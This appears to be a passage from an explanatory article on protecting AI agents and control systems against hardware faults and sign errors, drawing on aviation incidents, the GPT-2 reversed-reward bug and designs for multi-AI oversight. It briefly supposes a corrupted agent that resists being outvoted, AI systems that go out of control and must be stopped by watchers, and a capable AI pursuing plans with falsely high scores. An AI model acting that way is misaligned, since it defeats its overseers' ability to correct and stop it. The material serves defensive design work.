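Adding a fourth controller, D, lets the healthy controllers agree. If A is faulty and sends 2 °C to B and C but 8 °C to D, each of the three passes on the value it received. B, C and D then all have the values 2, 2 and 8, and choose the majority value, 2 °C. If D is faulty instead, A sends 5 °C to everyone and D may pass on 8 °C, but B and C each have 5, 5 and 8 and choose 5 °C. If A sends three different values, there is no majority, and the healthy controllers all use the same preset default.

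Digital signatures reduce the number of participants needed to three. If B can't alter a value that A has signed, B and C can show each other the conflicting messages A signed and know that A is at fault. A random bit flip is very unlikely to produce a valid signature.

The same problem can arise in a system with a central voter if a faulty thermometer sends different readings to the three copies. All three may then reason correctly and still disagree.

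### Programs and models that fail together

Three copies of one program contain the same bugs. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs for the same task, assuming the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test cases.

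Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures only on the same unusual inputs. Student programs for one task can't show how strongly failures coincide elsewhere, but they do show that writing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent.

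Language models seem to have the same problem. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking randomly among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

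These figures come from exam-style questions, and hardware faults don't depend on how hard a question is. The figures give reason to doubt that three different models will catch one another's errors of judgment, but not that three separate chips will catch an error caused by a particle strike.

### What identical copies catch and what they share

The table compares three identical copies of an agent with three agents built on different models. In both cases, the agents run on separate machines with the same type of chip.

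| Problem | Identical copies | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| A particle flips a bit in one machine | Caught | Caught |
| One machine has a defective core | Caught | Caught |
| A flipped bit changes one copy's goal | Caught | Caught |
| A fault in training corrupted the weights | Missed | Usually caught |
| The chip's design has a flaw | Often missed | Sometimes caught |
| The shared thermometer is wrong | Missed | Missed |
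| The operator typed the wrong target | Missed | Missed |
| The question is one that most models get wrong | Missed | Often missed |

Identical copies are most valuable for the fault in the third row. An agent may not notice that its target has changed to −5 °C, but two copies with the original target will outvote it. This works only if each copy keeps its own record of the target. If all three read it from one place in memory, a single bit flip changes the target for all of them, so the vote won't catch the error and the vaccines will freeze.

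### Keeping copies apart on one chip

Three separate machines are heavy and use a lot of power, so a spacecraft may have to run all three copies on one ordinary chip. Radshield, the system by Wang and colleagues whose latchup detector was described earlier, also protects against bit flips this way.

The processor cores on such a chip share a cache, a small, fast memory that often has no error correction. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a spacecraft finds its location by comparing a small image with many overlapping pieces of a large map. Two cores working on overlapping pieces may read the same pixels from the cache. If a particle has flipped a bit in those pixels, both cores compute the same wrong answer, which would then win a vote between copies. Running the copies one after another and clearing the cache in between prevents this but is slow.

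Radshield runs the copies in parallel but keeps them from sharing cached data:

1. The programmer splits the work into jobs and lists the memory that each one reads.
2. Radshield runs every job three times, on three different cores.
3. It never runs two jobs at once if they read any of the same memory. While one core works on one piece of the map, the others work on pieces that don't overlap with it.
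4. When a core finishes a job, it clears that job's data from the cache, so the next core to run the job has to fetch the data again from memory with error correction.
5. Radshield compares the three results and takes the majority.

Almost every job uses certain data, such as an encryption key or the weights of a neural network. Radshield gives each core its own copy of this data, which avoids constant clearing but uses more memory. If the main memory has no error correction either, the cores have to fetch their data from flash storage, which is slower.

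In tests on five typical spacecraft programs, Radshield took 7–77% longer than parallel copies with no cache protection, but it covered all of the relevant chip area, compared with 75% for those copies. The map search took 17 minutes under Radshield, compared with 42 minutes for three runs in a row. The neural network, however, used more energy under Radshield than in three runs in a row because it needed more cache clearing.

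The coverage figure comes from the chip's layout. The fault tests were small, with 20 runs for each method on the map search. Three runs ended in silent corruption without protection, and none did with Radshield, though one crashed. With no corruption in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The test software also couldn't flip a bit in the cache alone, so Wang and colleagues never reproduced the fault that the scheduling is meant to stop. The system runs on a Mars rover's coprocessor, but it had not yet caught a radiation error in space when they wrote the paper. The case for Radshield therefore depends mostly on its design, which is sound as long as the programmer lists the shared memory correctly and the operating system, which Radshield doesn't copy, keeps working.

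### Qantas Flight 72

Airliners have relied on redundant computers for decades, but two incidents show how a fault in one unit can still affect the flight. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia suddenly pitched down, throwing people against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

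The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. One began to send brief false values labelled as valid, while the other two kept working normally. Some of these false values were for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the flight computers responded by pushing the nose down.

Those computers did compare the three units. Normally they averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either one differed greatly from the other two, they ignored the current readings and used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost any single spike, but it couldn't handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Peer review, safety analysis and simulation had not revealed this weakness, and the ATSB knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours where it had caused a pitch-down.

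The correct readings were in the majority, but the aircraft still acted on the wrong one. Taking the middle of the three values would have excluded the spikes. The captain did something similar by hand when he noticed that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. He relied on the steady ones to fly the aircraft.

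Investigators concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but they couldn't find out why. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and radio interference all unlikely. The remaining candidate was a particle strike, which the ATSB had "insufficient evidence" to confirm or rule out. The same unit had failed this way once before, in 2006, and a second unit did so in December 2008. A particle can hit any unit, so the repeat suggests that the first unit was unusually susceptible to whatever triggered the fault.

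### The A320 event and recall of 2025

The JetBlue A320 that lost altitude on 30 October 2025 dropped about 100 feet in smooth air, with 22 minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Early accounts had suggested a much larger drop.

An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* says that the airline named ELAC 2 as the cause of the event in its report to the US regulator and replaced the computer. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says that the pitch-down lasted four or five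 seconds and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. If so, the aircraft had a working spare but still pitched down during the changeover.

In Europe, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates an emergency order from the previous November, required airlines to replace ELAC software version L104 before an affected aircraft's next flight. The earlier version, L103+, was acceptable. EASA warned that the malfunction could, at worst, move the elevators enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

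The role of radiation is still in dispute. Airbus (2025) pointed to intense solar radiation, although levels that day were normal and didn't rise sharply until 11 November. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) questions Airbus's explanation but doesn't rule out radiation, which it describes as quite capable of causing such malfunctions.

The Belgian space-weather centre STCE gives the fullest argument for a particle strike. According to its *Single Event Upset*, Airbus tested many possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a bit flip. Since there was no solar storm, STCE thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is the most plausible source.

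However, neither the NTSB's preliminary report nor EASA's directive of July 2026 refers to radiation. The report mentions a concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, and the directive mentions a malfunctioning ELAC. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the ELAC's manufacturer, Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers cite the French account of a switchover as evidence against the radiation explanation. But the two are compatible, because a bit flip in ELAC 2 could have caused the switchover.

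Identifying a cause by elimination is only reliable if the list of alternatives is complete. The ATSB also eliminated almost everything else in the Qantas case, and still declined to attribute the fault to a particle. (STCE's article says the bureau considered a bit flip extremely unlikely, but the bureau's report doesn't say that.) A bit flip is a reasonable explanation for the A320 event, perhaps the best available, but no public evidence confirms it. Airbus could fix the aircraft without confirming the cause, because software can be made to tolerate a corrupted value regardless of what corrupted it.

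### When an agent's copies disagree with it

An agent that can see the other copies' answers, rather than only sending its own to a voter, can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose each of three identical copies errs independently 1% of the time, and one sees that the other two agree on a different answer. In a million decisions, it will be the only one in error about 9,800 times. It will be right while the other two agree on a wrong answer only about 100 times, even if two wrong copies always give the same answer. It should therefore be about 99% confident that the error is its own. The calibration rule implies that rechecking its reasoning and finding no mistake should barely change that confidence.

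If an agent has only one other copy to compare with, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. If their chips are equally reliable, each copy is equally likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the chips' error histories can show which copy is more likely to be wrong. If an agent on a chip that errs 1% of the time disagrees with a copy on a chip that errs 0.1% of the time, there is a 91% chance that the agent is the one in error.

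A two-to-one vote against an agent is weaker evidence that the agent is wrong if the other two copies share something that it doesn't. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault in a given hour, while the other two copies both read a thermometer that has a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong. If they disagree with the agent, the odds are about ten to one that the agent is right. The agent should compare inputs with them before it defers. If the inputs differ, someone should check the thermometers. If the inputs match, the agent can run the same step on another machine.

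Disagreement between different models needs even more care, because healthy models often disagree. An agent can estimate its chance of being wrong from how similar disagreements turned out. For example, if two of three models agreed, and past records show that the dissenting model was wrong in 30 such cases and the other two were both wrong in 10, an agent in the minority has a 75% chance of being wrong. If the two counts were equal, the majority would be no more likely to be right than the minority.

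If a fault has changed an agent's target temperature to −5 °C, the agent may correctly conclude that its own memory is the damaged copy and still not want to be outvoted, because it now prefers colder rooms. For this reason, the voter, like an external stop, shouldn't need the agent's consent, and no copy should be able to change the voter or the other copies.

Designers also have to choose how many copies must agree before the system acts. If each of three copies independently errs 1% of the time and all three must agree, a wrong command gets through at most once in a million decisions, but at least one copy blocks a correct command about 3% of the time. Blocking that many correct commands is reasonable for a rare and irreversible action such as destroying stock, but not for routine cooling.

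### When more watchers raise the risk

Several AI systems can also watch each other and shut down any that misbehave. In *“Redundant” AI alignment*, the blogger quevivasbien uses a simple model to examine whether this makes people safer. Each of $n$ systems has a level of capability and a chance of going out of control, which may depend on that level. If one does go out of control, the others can stop it only if their combined capability exceeds its own.

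In the worst case, the systems can't combine their strength at all, so nothing can stop the most capable one, and the outcome depends on whether it goes wrong. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a system's chance of going wrong is a tenth of its capability, a single system has an average risk of 5%. Adding systems raises the risk because the most capable one is likely to be more capable, and in this example more capable systems are more likely to go wrong. With ten systems, the most capable has an average capability of about 0.91, so the risk is 9.1%.

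If the systems can combine their strengths perfectly, the result reverses. The strongest of ten is stronger than the other nine combined in only about one in 363,000 cases, so the risk falls below one in three million.

The blog post also simulates cases in between, using guesses for how well systems cooperate and how easily one can evade the rest. While the systems had fairly similar capabilities, using 200 of them kept the risk at or below about 1% with high confidence. Once some became far more capable than others, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with 200. The exact percentages depend heavily on the guesses, but the finding that risk depends on cooperation and the capability gap does not.

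The post acknowledges that the model doesn't account for systems that might conspire or whose capabilities might not be independent, and that either problem would make watching less effective. Watchers may also miss the same errors as the systems they watch. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

For hardware faults, what a watcher is allowed to do matters more than how capable it is. Suppose an agent controlling the temperature of vaccine storage rooms has a one-in-a-million chance each hour of a dangerous fault, and a watcher catches 90% of these faults. The remaining risk is 0.1 in a million per hour. If the watcher can also set the temperatures and is just as likely to develop a dangerous fault, it adds a risk of one in a million, and the total of 1.1 in a million is higher than with no watcher. If the watcher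 can only hand control of the rooms to their thermostats, its own faults cause some unnecessary handovers, but the risk to the vaccines stays close to 0.1 in a million.

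## Goals and commands that tolerate a flipped bit

A watcher is safest when all it can do is put the system into a safe state. Engineers can apply the same principle to the numbers and codes inside an agent, choosing them so that a small error has a harmless result. This matters most for the goal. If one stored bit means "maximise" when it is 0 and "minimise" when it is 1, a single fault makes the agent pursue the opposite of its goal.

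### The reversed reward in GPT-2

The best-known reversal of this kind came from a software bug, not a hardware fault. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time, and a second network learned from their choices to give each continuation a score $r$. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

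$$R = r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation $y$ of passage $x$, and $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to ordinary English, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a model in one test wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

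A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of $R$ would have rewarded GPT-2 for moving away from English, so it would have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so GPT-2 still learned to write fluently while learning to get the lowest possible score.

The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so GPT-2 learned to write it, even when it started from an innocent passage. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. The bug changes this to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The table shows the effect in an invented example with $\beta=0.5$.

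| Continuation | Score | Original model | Trained as intended | Trained with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 30% | 95.9% | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69.9% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Sexually explicit | −5 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 96.9% |

The developers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run had ended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, anyone rating the text could have stopped the training.

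Running copies of the program on separate machines wouldn't have helped, because every copy would have had the same bug. A simple known-answer test probably would have helped, provided it checked the final number that training uses. Every few minutes, the software could score one pleasant and one offensive continuation and stop if the offensive one scored higher.

A hardware fault could have the same effect if it flipped the sign bit of a stored multiplier that applies only to $r$. The KL penalty that kept the reversed model fluent is still common, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

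### Keeping a goal far from the worst outcomes

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that designers keep an AI far, in design space, from any AI that would cause something worse than human extinction. An AI that contains an exact description $V$ of everything people value is one sign away from an AI that maximises $-V$, which would seek out whatever people would hate most.

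One apparent fix is to give the AI a decoy goal, $U=V+W$, where $W$ makes some trivial event, such as a particular string of characters written on a piece of paper, the worst possible outcome. An AI with a reversed goal would then cover the universe in such pieces of paper. That would still kill everyone, but it would be no worse than extinction. The table uses invented values.

| World | $V$ | $W$ | Whole goal reversed: $-V-W$ | Only $V$ reversed: $-V+W$ |
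|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Extinction | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Worse than extinction | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| Extinction, with the paper everywhere | −100 | −10,000 | **10,100** | −9,900 |

Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't work. An intact AI would realise that nobody would mass-produce such paper unless the paper appeared in the AI's own goal, so it would leave $W$ out of any successor it built. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it so little weight that the AI puts only a little effort into preventing it.

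Online commenters pointed out a second problem, shown in the last column. If a fault reverses $V$ but not $W$, the decoy does nothing. The GPT-2 bug in effect did this, reversing one term of the reward but not the other.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to keep information about the worst outcomes out of the AI. An early AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators haven't approved. It would then lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death, and reversing its goal wouldn't provide that information. The drawback is that such an AI shouldn't try to learn human values in general, because anything that can identify what people want most can also identify what they want least. It could still learn from labelled examples if people used the same "bad" label for death and for everything worse.

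The vaccine store's agent could use the same approach. If its goal ranks every way of losing stock by cost, reversing the goal will make the agent look for the most expensive one. If the agent can only choose temperatures between 2 and 8 °C, reversing the goal might make it choose the least suitable of these, but it can't freeze the vaccines.

Yudkowsky doesn't think distance can protect against ordinary catastrophes. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is always a small change away from one that gives −34, and any AI powerful enough to prevent a disaster is similarly close to one that could cause it. In those cases, designers can only try to prevent the error. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set, so he thinks it is reasonable to stay well away from them.

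### Clean reversal or simple breakdown

Several people in online discussions doubted that a damaged AI would competently pursue the opposite of its goal. They argued that most sign errors would just stop it from working. For example, some learning programs get a bonus for trying new strategies, and reversing that bonus would make them avoid learning anything. One commenter compared this to sorting comments on a website. Reversing the sort order puts the worst comments at the top, but reversing the effect of an upvote mostly brings up comments that nobody has voted on.

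Another commenter considered a brain-like AI in which a simple module trains a more capable one by rewarding it. If the rewards were reversed from the start, the capable module would probably never learn much. If they were reversed later, its goals would change gradually, and it might shut itself down or email the programmers while it still had most of its old goals. If the capable module's values all changed sign at once, it would also become averse to having good ideas, because the design uses the same system to value ends and means.

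GPT-2 is a counterexample, because it wrote as fluently towards the reversed goal as towards the intended one. The commenter replied that GPT-2 isn't built like a brain. It probably mattered more that GPT-2 had learned to write in earlier training, and the bug affected only what it used that skill for. A clean reversal is therefore most plausible in a system that keeps its abilities separate from its goal, as the classical model of an agent does.

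They also disagreed about whether developers would notice in time. Some thought tests would easily catch a system doing the opposite of its job. Others replied that every kind of check fails sometimes, and that a reversal can happen after testing. A programmer might reverse the meaning of a yes-or-no database field without updating the software that reads it, and a system still learning from that data would start optimizing for worse results.

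A random particle strike is unlikely to exactly reverse an agent's goal. If an agent takes up 14 gigabytes and one bit holds the sign of its goal, a random flip has a one in 112 billion chance of hitting that bit, and error-correcting memory would usually repair it. A programming mistake is a more likely cause, because programmers regularly edit the lines of code that contain the signs.

### A goal that works with either sign

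Stuart Armstrong suggested a goal that still works if its sign is flipped. Let $U$ measure how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $X$ be a trivial feature that the agent can set to 1 or −1. The agent maximises $X\times U$.

In the vaccine store, $U$ could be the share of the stock still usable, and $X$ could be an indicator light, with green for 1 and red for −1.

| Light | Usable stock | $XU$ | Reversed: $-XU$ |
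|---|---|---|---|
| Green | All | **1** | −1 |
| Green | None | 0 | 0 |
| Red | All | −1 | **1** |
| Red | None | 0 | 0 |

A sound agent turns the light green and looks after the vaccines. A reversed agent turns the light red and still looks after them, because a large $U$ now gives it the highest score. The night engineer could also tell from the red light what had happened.

The device fails if the fault is inside $U$. Suppose the software calculates $U$ as $1-d$, where $d$ is the share of the stock that has spoiled. If a flipped sign turns this into $1+d$, the agent gets its highest score, 2, by turning the light green and spoiling everything. Reversing the overall sign as well wouldn't help, since the agent would turn the light red and still spoil everything.

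$X$ can also fail. If the light sticks on red, the best score a sound agent can get is 0, by letting all the stock spoil. Armstrong later suggested making $X$ a historical fact, fixed ten seconds after the agent starts. The agent then doesn't have to control anything, but a reversal after that point makes it aim for $U=0$. The goal is still safer than $V$ if the designers give extinction a score of 0 and no outcome a lower score. However, a flipped bit in the agent's record of $X$ would now reverse a sound agent.

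### Permissions that one flip cannot forge

Engineers have dealt with flipped bits in simpler machines for decades. *Mitigating data corruption* (2014) recommends error-correcting memory for safety-critical systems. Programmers can also make important values hard to change by accident.

Many programs store "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and count anything other than 0 as a yes. If a 16-bit permission is set to 0, flipping any of its 16 bits grants it. A safer choice is a pair of codes that differ in every position, such as these two, which programmers write as 0x3CA5 and 0xC35A:

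- **refuse:** 0011 1100 1010 0101
- **permit:** 1100 0011 0101 1010

The program acts only if it finds the exact code for permission, and treats the other 65,535 possible values as a refusal. All 16 bits would have to flip to turn the refusal code into the permission code. Each code has eight 0s and eight 1s, so a failure that sets every bit to the same value also leads to a refusal. If random bits overwrite the stored code, the chance that they grant permission is one in 65,536.

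The program could repair damaged codes by choosing the nearer valid one, but nine flips would then be enough to turn a refusal into a permission. When the action is dangerous, it is better to refuse if the code is invalid. *C boolean invalid values handling*, a question on a programming forum, points out that an invalid value is also useful evidence of a fault. For some commands, though, refusing is dangerous. If the code controls whether a vaccine store's cooling stays on, an invalid value should leave it on.

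Every part of the program has to follow the convention. In *Fundamentals of Logic*, a thread on another programming forum, a programmer describes old code that stored "true" and "false" as values differing in 13 of 16 bits. A newer function checked only whether the value was 0, so it treated "false", which was not 0, as true. Witteman likewise argues in *Secure Application Programming in the presence of Side Channel Attacks* that defences against attacks that change a program's behaviour are needed throughout the code.

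Codes that differ in many bits protect a stored permission, but when the processor compares it with the correct code, the result is a single yes or no that one flipped bit could change. One remedy is to require more than one step for a dangerous action. NASA requires that no single software event can start an identified hazard, and that safety-critical software reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. An agent might have to send one command to unlock the disposal system and another to destroy stock.

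Another remedy is to keep the code off the machine that might fail. Nuclear weapons use a "unique signal", a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) describes it as a key part of protection against unintended detonation. If no equipment between the sender and the lock stores the pattern, engineers don't have to predict how all that equipment would behave in a fire. In the vaccine store, the night engineer could type a 64-bit code to allow stock to be destroyed. If the agent had never stored the code, random errors in it would have almost no chance of producing the code.

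These methods protect against damaged commands but not against bad decisions. An agent with a corrupted goal can still send both commands in the right order, so it also matters that someone other than the agent holds the code.

### Arithmetic that exposes its own errors

A related method protects numbers during calculations, which ordinary memory codes can't do. The program multiplies every whole number by a constant, say 59. It stores 5 as 295 and 3 as 177, and their sum, 472, is 59 × 8. Flipping one bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 59, so the result no longer divides evenly by 59 and the program can detect the error.

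This check can't detect a flip in a separate sign bit, because −295 is also a multiple of 59. Adding another constant, such as 7, to the product fixes this. The program then stores 5 as 302, and if the sign flips, subtracting 7 from −302 gives −309, which isn't a multiple of 59.

Engineers who protected a majority voter with codes of this kind tested it with every possible one-bit and two-bit error. They eliminated all the silent corruption, but only after fixing mistakes in their implementation. The method suits whole numbers such as counts and commands, but is much harder to use with the rounded arithmetic of most neural networks.

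### Range limits and training with faults

Range limits are simpler. If the agent accepts only targets between 2 and 8 °C, it will reject −5 °C. In the 32-bit format described earlier, any single flip of a 5 °C target either takes it outside this range or leaves it between 2.5 and 7 °C, which is safe for the vaccines. A flip in one of the limits does no harm unless the target also changes.

Software can limit a neural network's activations in the same way. It records the largest values in normal use and reduces anything larger to that limit. In the earlier example, a single entry with a value of one million made the other 4,095 almost vanish. If the software had first reduced that entry to 20, the others would have shrunk by only about 5%. Limiting a value doesn't stop the agent, so a false alarm does little harm.

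Limits don't help when the wrong value is an ordinary one, such as a weight with the wrong sign. For these errors, developers can train the network with faults. At each training step, the software flips random bits in a temporary copy of the weights or activations, measures the loss, and adjusts the real weights to reduce it. For small random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight $w_i$, the average loss is about

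$$L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

The second term is large when small changes in the weights sharply raise the loss, so training favors weights that are less sensitive to them.

Very large errors don't fit this approximation, and rare ones may never come up in training. The earlier estimate for OPT-125M was that one random flip in four million could ruin the model, so a million training steps with one flip each would have only a 22% chance of including such a flip. Training with faults should therefore protect better against common, moderate errors than against flips in the few bits that matter most, which need error-correcting memory or checksums.

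### Goals spread across billions of weights

Most of these methods assume that engineers know where the goal is stored. In a language model, the goal is spread across the weights, so engineers can't replace it with a code that differs from every other valid code in many bits, or check that it falls within a set range.

When the goal is spread out, no single sign bit reverses it, although deliberately chosen flips could still do serious damage. But if many small errors do change the goal, there is no separate value to compare it with.

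Error-correcting memory and checksums still work because they protect bits regardless of what they mean. Limiting activations and training with faults also still work. Command codes that differ from each other in many bits remain useful outside the model, in the software that decides whether to carry out the model's commands. During training, the reward still has an explicit sign that developers can test, as GPT-2's did.

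Part of an agent's goal may also be in its written instructions. In the usual text encoding, "maximise" and "minimise" differ by four bits. Only one of those bits is in the second letter, and flipping it turns "maximise" into "miximise", which a model would probably treat as a typo for "maximise". Numbers are more fragile because one flip can change "5 °C" to "1 °C", "4 °C" or "7 °C". If the instruction were to keep the room at 5 °C and never below 2 °C, a change from 5 to 1 would create a contradiction that the model might detect.

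### When a search favors faulty scores

An agent that searches for the best plan is more exposed to errors than one that evaluates a single plan. Suppose it scores a million plans, and each score has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that makes it far too high. The chance of at least one such score is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx63\%,$$

and the agent will choose a plan that has one. With only a thousand plans, the chance is 0.1%. The agent doesn't have to want a wrong score. It just picks the highest number, and faults can produce very high numbers.

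Some faults also depend on the data, like the ByteDance GPU that failed only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. A powerful search might therefore keep finding plans that its hardware scores wrongly. One participant in an online debate argued that a very capable AI could pursue such a plan without any change to its goal or code.

Another replied that the AI would want to prevent this. If it considered the possibility in general terms, it would normally see that acting on a false score leads to a bad result, and it could add checks or redundant hardware. The first agreed, but pointed out that the AI would have to think of this before its search found a plan with a false score, because afterwards that plan would look like the best one available.

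Engineers can avoid depending on that order by building in the checks from the start. If no real plan can score above 1, the software can discard any that does. It can also score the winning plan again on a different type of chip, which is unlikely to make the same mistake.
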